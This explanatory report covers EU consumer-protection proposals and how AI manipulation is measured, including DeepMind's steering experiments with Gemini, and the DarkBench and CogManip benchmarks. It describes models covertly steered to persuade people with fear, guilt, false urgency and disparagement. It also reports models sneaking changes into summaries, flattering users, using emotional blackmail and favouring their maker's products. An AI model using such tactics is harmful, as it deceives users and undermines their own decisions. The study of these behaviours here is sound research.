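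| Information asymmetry | Lack of independent advice | Missing information about data use | Deceptive techniques, if significant harm is likely | Misleading claims and omissions |

Fatigue is the hardest of the five for the law to address. A rule can shorten a cancellation process, but a company usually can't know that a customer hasn't slept, and few people would want it to find out. The proposal has a similar difficulty with personalised prices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says the ban on harmful personalised pricing would apply only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not have to collect extra data to check. This protects privacy, but traders may also prefer not to know. The ban on manipulative interfaces avoids the problem because it applies regardless of who the user is.

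According to the same blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The article on targeted advertising covers only minors and sensitive data, such as health data.

In early December 2026, the proposal still had to go through the European Parliament and the Council before becoming law. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The nine seconds it takes to refuse a cookie notice would therefore count as harm, even though no single user would complain about them.

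The proposal would require companies to let people turn off addictive features such as autoplay, but companies could leave them on by default. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an "off" switch in the settings puts the responsibility on users, even though the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly consents.

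Turning autoplay off by default would suit people who never change their settings, and it wouldn't be especially paternalistic, because anyone who wanted autoplay could still turn it on. But it would also give every app a reason to ask for consent, so tired users would face another prompt. How much the change protected them would depend on whether they could refuse with one click and how soon the app could ask again.

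## How manipulation by AI systems is measured

A regulator enforcing the ban on manipulative AI has to determine whether a particular system manipulates people. Counting the users it persuades isn't enough, because the count doesn't show how they were persuaded. It also leaves out failed attempts at manipulation, such as when a chatbot tries to frighten people but doesn't succeed.

Researchers have begun to measure attempts and results separately. A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. Its efficacy is how much people's beliefs and actions change after they talk to it. The two measures correspond to two kinds of harm that *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to make up their own mind,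 and it occurs even if they decide well. Outcome harm comes from the decision itself, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, good arguments might persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when neither side knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, measured both in a study published in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

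Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, the stronger of which had worse or less certain side effects.

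The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. In the explicit steering group, people talked to an AI with secret instructions to win them over to one side using manipulative cues. In the non-explicit steering group, the AI also had a secret goal, but its instructions didn't mention the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The control group turned over flip cards that also argued for one side.

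Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced two further choices. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. The other involved money, and participants could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, invest it, or give it up for a trial of the supplement. (The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and explained this at the end.)

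An opinion counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the AI or the cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome compared with the flip cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second.

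| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Opinion flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that the AI did no better than the cards. The 1.52 for money in finance comes from 713 people who invested their bonus after talking to the explicitly steered AI and 431 who didn't, compared with 531 and 489 in the card group:

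(713 ÷ 431) ÷ (531 ÷ 489) ≈ 1.52.

As with the sleepless students, the shares differed less than the odds: 62% invested, compared with 52%. For the largest odds ratio in the table, 4.76, the share of people who strengthened their opinion was nearly three times as high, at 49% compared with 17%.

### More cues, similar results

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of the AI's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. A language model counted the cues, and only in the policy conversations, so those allow the clearest comparison. The explicitly steered AI used cues in more than three times as many of its responses, but the two versions had statistically indistinguishable effects on all four policy outcomes. Among people who started on the other side, about 49% changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, compared with 31%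 in the card group. Just under 15% donated in each AI group.

Explicit steering had a reliably larger effect on three of the eight outcomes in finance and health. Nobody counted manipulative cues in those conversations, so extra manipulation may or may not explain the larger effect.

The policy result resembles the one in Sabour's trial, where giving the AI a list of tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden aim. In both cases, the AI may not have needed the tactics because it was already giving people a one-sided account. The political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that making many claims can persuade people without appealing to fear or guilt.

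Even the non-explicitly steered AI had a covert goal, so the 8.8% does not measure how often ordinary users meet these cues. The researchers also generated conversations in which another language model played the participant. In some of these, the AI was told only to help the participant decide, and it used cues in 1.9% of its responses.

### What counts as success

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy because it counts every change of mind, including any that came from a good argument. A person who put more money in the safe fund after learning how it spreads risk would count the same as one who did so because the AI scared them.

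The choices also had no wrong answers, because either fund could suit a sensible investor and people can reasonably disagree about facial recognition. So the experiments can't show whether the AI made people worse at telling good options from bad ones, which is what d′ would measure. Sabour's trial came closer to measuring this because each problem had one best option.

Some of the actions are hard to interpret too. In finance, people invested their bonus in whatever strategy they had just chosen, so someone who had rejected the AI's advice could still invest. Investing shows confidence in the chosen strategy, which a conversation might increase whether or not the person took the advice.

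Ethics also limits such experiments. The EU's ban applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely, and researchers can't deliberately cause such harm to participants. They can observe small losses and argue about whether larger ones would follow.

### Weak effects in health

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a blog post that accompanied the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the flip cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened the opinions of 58% of the people who already leaned their way or were neutral, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 17% for the finance cards.

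With explicit steering, the AI strengthened opinions in 59% of such people in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance. Raw percentages are also an imperfect way to compare subjects, because people probably care less about a supplement they have just heard of than about a national policy. Even so, a low odds ratio in health is poor evidence that people are hard to influence there.

The wording of the cards may explain their strength. The health cards were written as reviews from other users, including one who said they fell asleep within 15 minutes. The finance cards summarised analysts' views, and the policy cards were presented as summaries of search results.

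The AI also seems to have been worse at discussing health. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did. People in the health experiments rated the AI as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than people in the other experiments did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made the AI stick closely to the information in its instructions.

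### Differences between countries

All 12 outcomes differed between at least two of the countries. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit in principle and with money in the health and policy experiments, although their opinions strengthened less often. An evaluation that measured only opinions would therefore have ranked the countries differently from one that measured actions.

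The UK and the US were more alike. According to the paper's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between them showed no significant difference. But four outcomes in three subjects make only 12 comparisons, and the paper's table shows 7 of them as not significant.

These tests pooled everyone in each country, including those who saw only the cards. They show that people in different countries change their minds or give money at different rates, but not that the AI's added effect differs between countries. The policies also differed. Indians, for example, considered farm subsidies, while Britons considered the tax on private school fees. Akbulut and colleagues are right that results from one country may not hold in another, but the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the questions.

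### Which cues went with a change of mind

The researchers looked for eight cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging other people or groups
- making the user doubt the people and institutions around him
- making him doubt his own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

People were less likely to change their opinions in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it sowed doubt about their environment or disparaged others. No manipulative cue was significantly associated with signing petitions or donating.

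These correlations don't show that fear and guilt are ineffective, because the AI may have turned to fear when it was already losing the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that it talks to 100 stubborn people, 10% of whom will change their minds whatever it says, and 100 open-minded people, 50% of whom will. If it tries fear on 60 of the stubborn people and 20 of the open-minded ones, 20% of those who hear an appeal to fear will change their minds, compared with 37% of the rest, even though fear has no effect on anybody.

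The researchers also didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests. With eight cues and four outcomes, they could have tested up to 32 correlations, though they left out the rarest cues. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 32 would look significant by chance. Another reason for caution is that earlier research cited by El-Sayed and colleagues found that guilt makes people more likely to agree. A better test would give everyone the same arguments and add an appeal to guilt for a randomly chosen half.

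All three groups received one-sided information, and the eight cues don't include selecting only favourable facts. El-Sayed and colleagues had listed this "cherry-picking", along with flattery and false authority, in their broader account of how AI systems persuade, but the study didn't count any of the three. An AI could therefore score zero for propensity while leaving out every fact against its side.

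Even the cues the study did count are hard to identify. The language model that did the counting was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed with ordinary raters slightly less often than chance would predict, and with the language model only a little more often. If the model wrongly flagged just 4% of innocent responses, those errors would make up nearly half of the 8.8%. An error rate that small could not easily explain the gap between 8.8% and 30.3%.

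### Benchmarks without human participants

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 single prompts, then used three of the same models to check all the replies for six kinds of dark pattern. On average, 48% of replies contained a dark pattern. The most common was "sneaking" (79%), in which a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase, and the least common was sycophancy (13%).

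The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so 48% isn't the rate in everyday use. All the models tested date from before 2025. The average also combines very different faults, including writing harmful content, which need not manipulate the user. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 48%, but GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful content more often (69% against 37%) and Gemini sneaked more often (94% against 69%).

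Kran and colleagues conclude that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products. Their test can detect such favouritism, but a model could learn it from its training data without anyone intending it. Liu, Jing and colleagues have since extended the benchmark in *DarkBench+*.

Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade someone. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone on subjects such as radicalisation, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did. This is useful to know before releasing a model, even though the study did not measure whether the arguments would have worked.

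A single prompt can't reveal a strategy that develops over several exchanges, so *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in four-turn conversations. These covered 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a product or planning a career. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies and how well the user had resisted.

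Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored significantly higher for manipulation than the other nine. GPT-5.4 scored lower than those four despite being about as capable, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative. The researchers also changed the instructions of two models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell. A developer could use such a test to compare two sets of instructions in an afternoon, without trying either on people.

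The resistance scores deserve less trust. The simulated user's instructions gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses, so its wavering partly reflects them. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance, but the same judge gave both scores after reading the conversation. A high manipulation score might well have led the judge to give a lower resistance score.

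Other parts of the setup could also have biased the judge toward finding manipulation. It had access to the tested model's private reasoning, and its instructions were not to give a zero lightly and to count pretending to be neutral as a strategy. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on that strategy after the researchers told the model to be objective, so the judge may have misclassified some real neutrality as manipulation. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of human raters, which means the two shared only about a fifth of their variation.

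DeepMind's study directly compares real and simulated users. With simulated participants, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The researchers could also give the AI more aggressive instructions when no person would read the results, which may explain some of the gap. A benchmark with simulated users can rank models by how often they attempt manipulation, but it can't show that an attempt succeeded because it doesn't measure any real person's beliefs or payments.

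### Coverage of the five vulnerabilities

The table groups the items scored in the three tests by the vulnerability each one mainly exploits. Some items fit more than one row. Disparaging a group, for instance, stirs anger and discredits what its members say.

| | Cues in DeepMind's study | Scored in DarkBench or CogManip | Not scored separately in any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | False urgency or scarcity | False urgency, blurred concepts | Distraction, overlong answers |
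| Emotion | Fear, guilt, disparaging others | Emotional blackmail, feigned friendship | Curiosity, attachment built over months |
| Fatigue | None | None directly | Lack of sleep, repeated requests |
| Status | Pressure to conform, doubt in one's own perception | False authority, sycophancy | Imitating someone the target knows |
| Information asymmetry | False promises, doubt about other sources | Invented facts, altered summaries, favouring the maker's products | Leaving out relevant facts |

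An entry in the table means only that a test checks for the cue. DeepMind's study measured real outcomes for whole conversations, but it didn't vary the cues one at a time, so it can't show the effect of any single cue.

Fatigue is the clearest gap in measurement. The closest item is CogManip's category for dependence, which includes needlessly prolonging a conversation. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out nagging, which they think could appear in apps that send notifications. Researchers could test the effect of repeated requests, without depriving anyone of sleep, by comparing people the AI asks again after a refusal with people it asks only once.

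Long relationships are harder to study. DeepMind's participants had to complete at least five exchanges, and the study didn't cover companionship, romance or mental health. In CogManip, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence appeared mainly towards the end of the four turns, which suggests short tests may stop too early. Rates per response also don't show how cues add up. If each response independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a user would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one in five responses and a 99% chance in fifty. In practice, cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so some users would see many and others none.

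None of the three tests measured whether people still endorsed their decisions later. DeepMind's participants watched a video at the end explaining the experiment, and the researchers could have asked them then whether they still wanted to donate.

All three tests also used only text. A voice can convey urgency or affection that a transcript leaves out, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which people tended to find louder speech more persuasive. King says that DeepMind will next study audio, video and images, as well as AI systems that can take actions for the user. The company has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities, and it uses experiments like these to test its models against that threshold. Until it also tests speech, it could miss a model that stays below the threshold in writing but is much more persuasive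 on the telephone.
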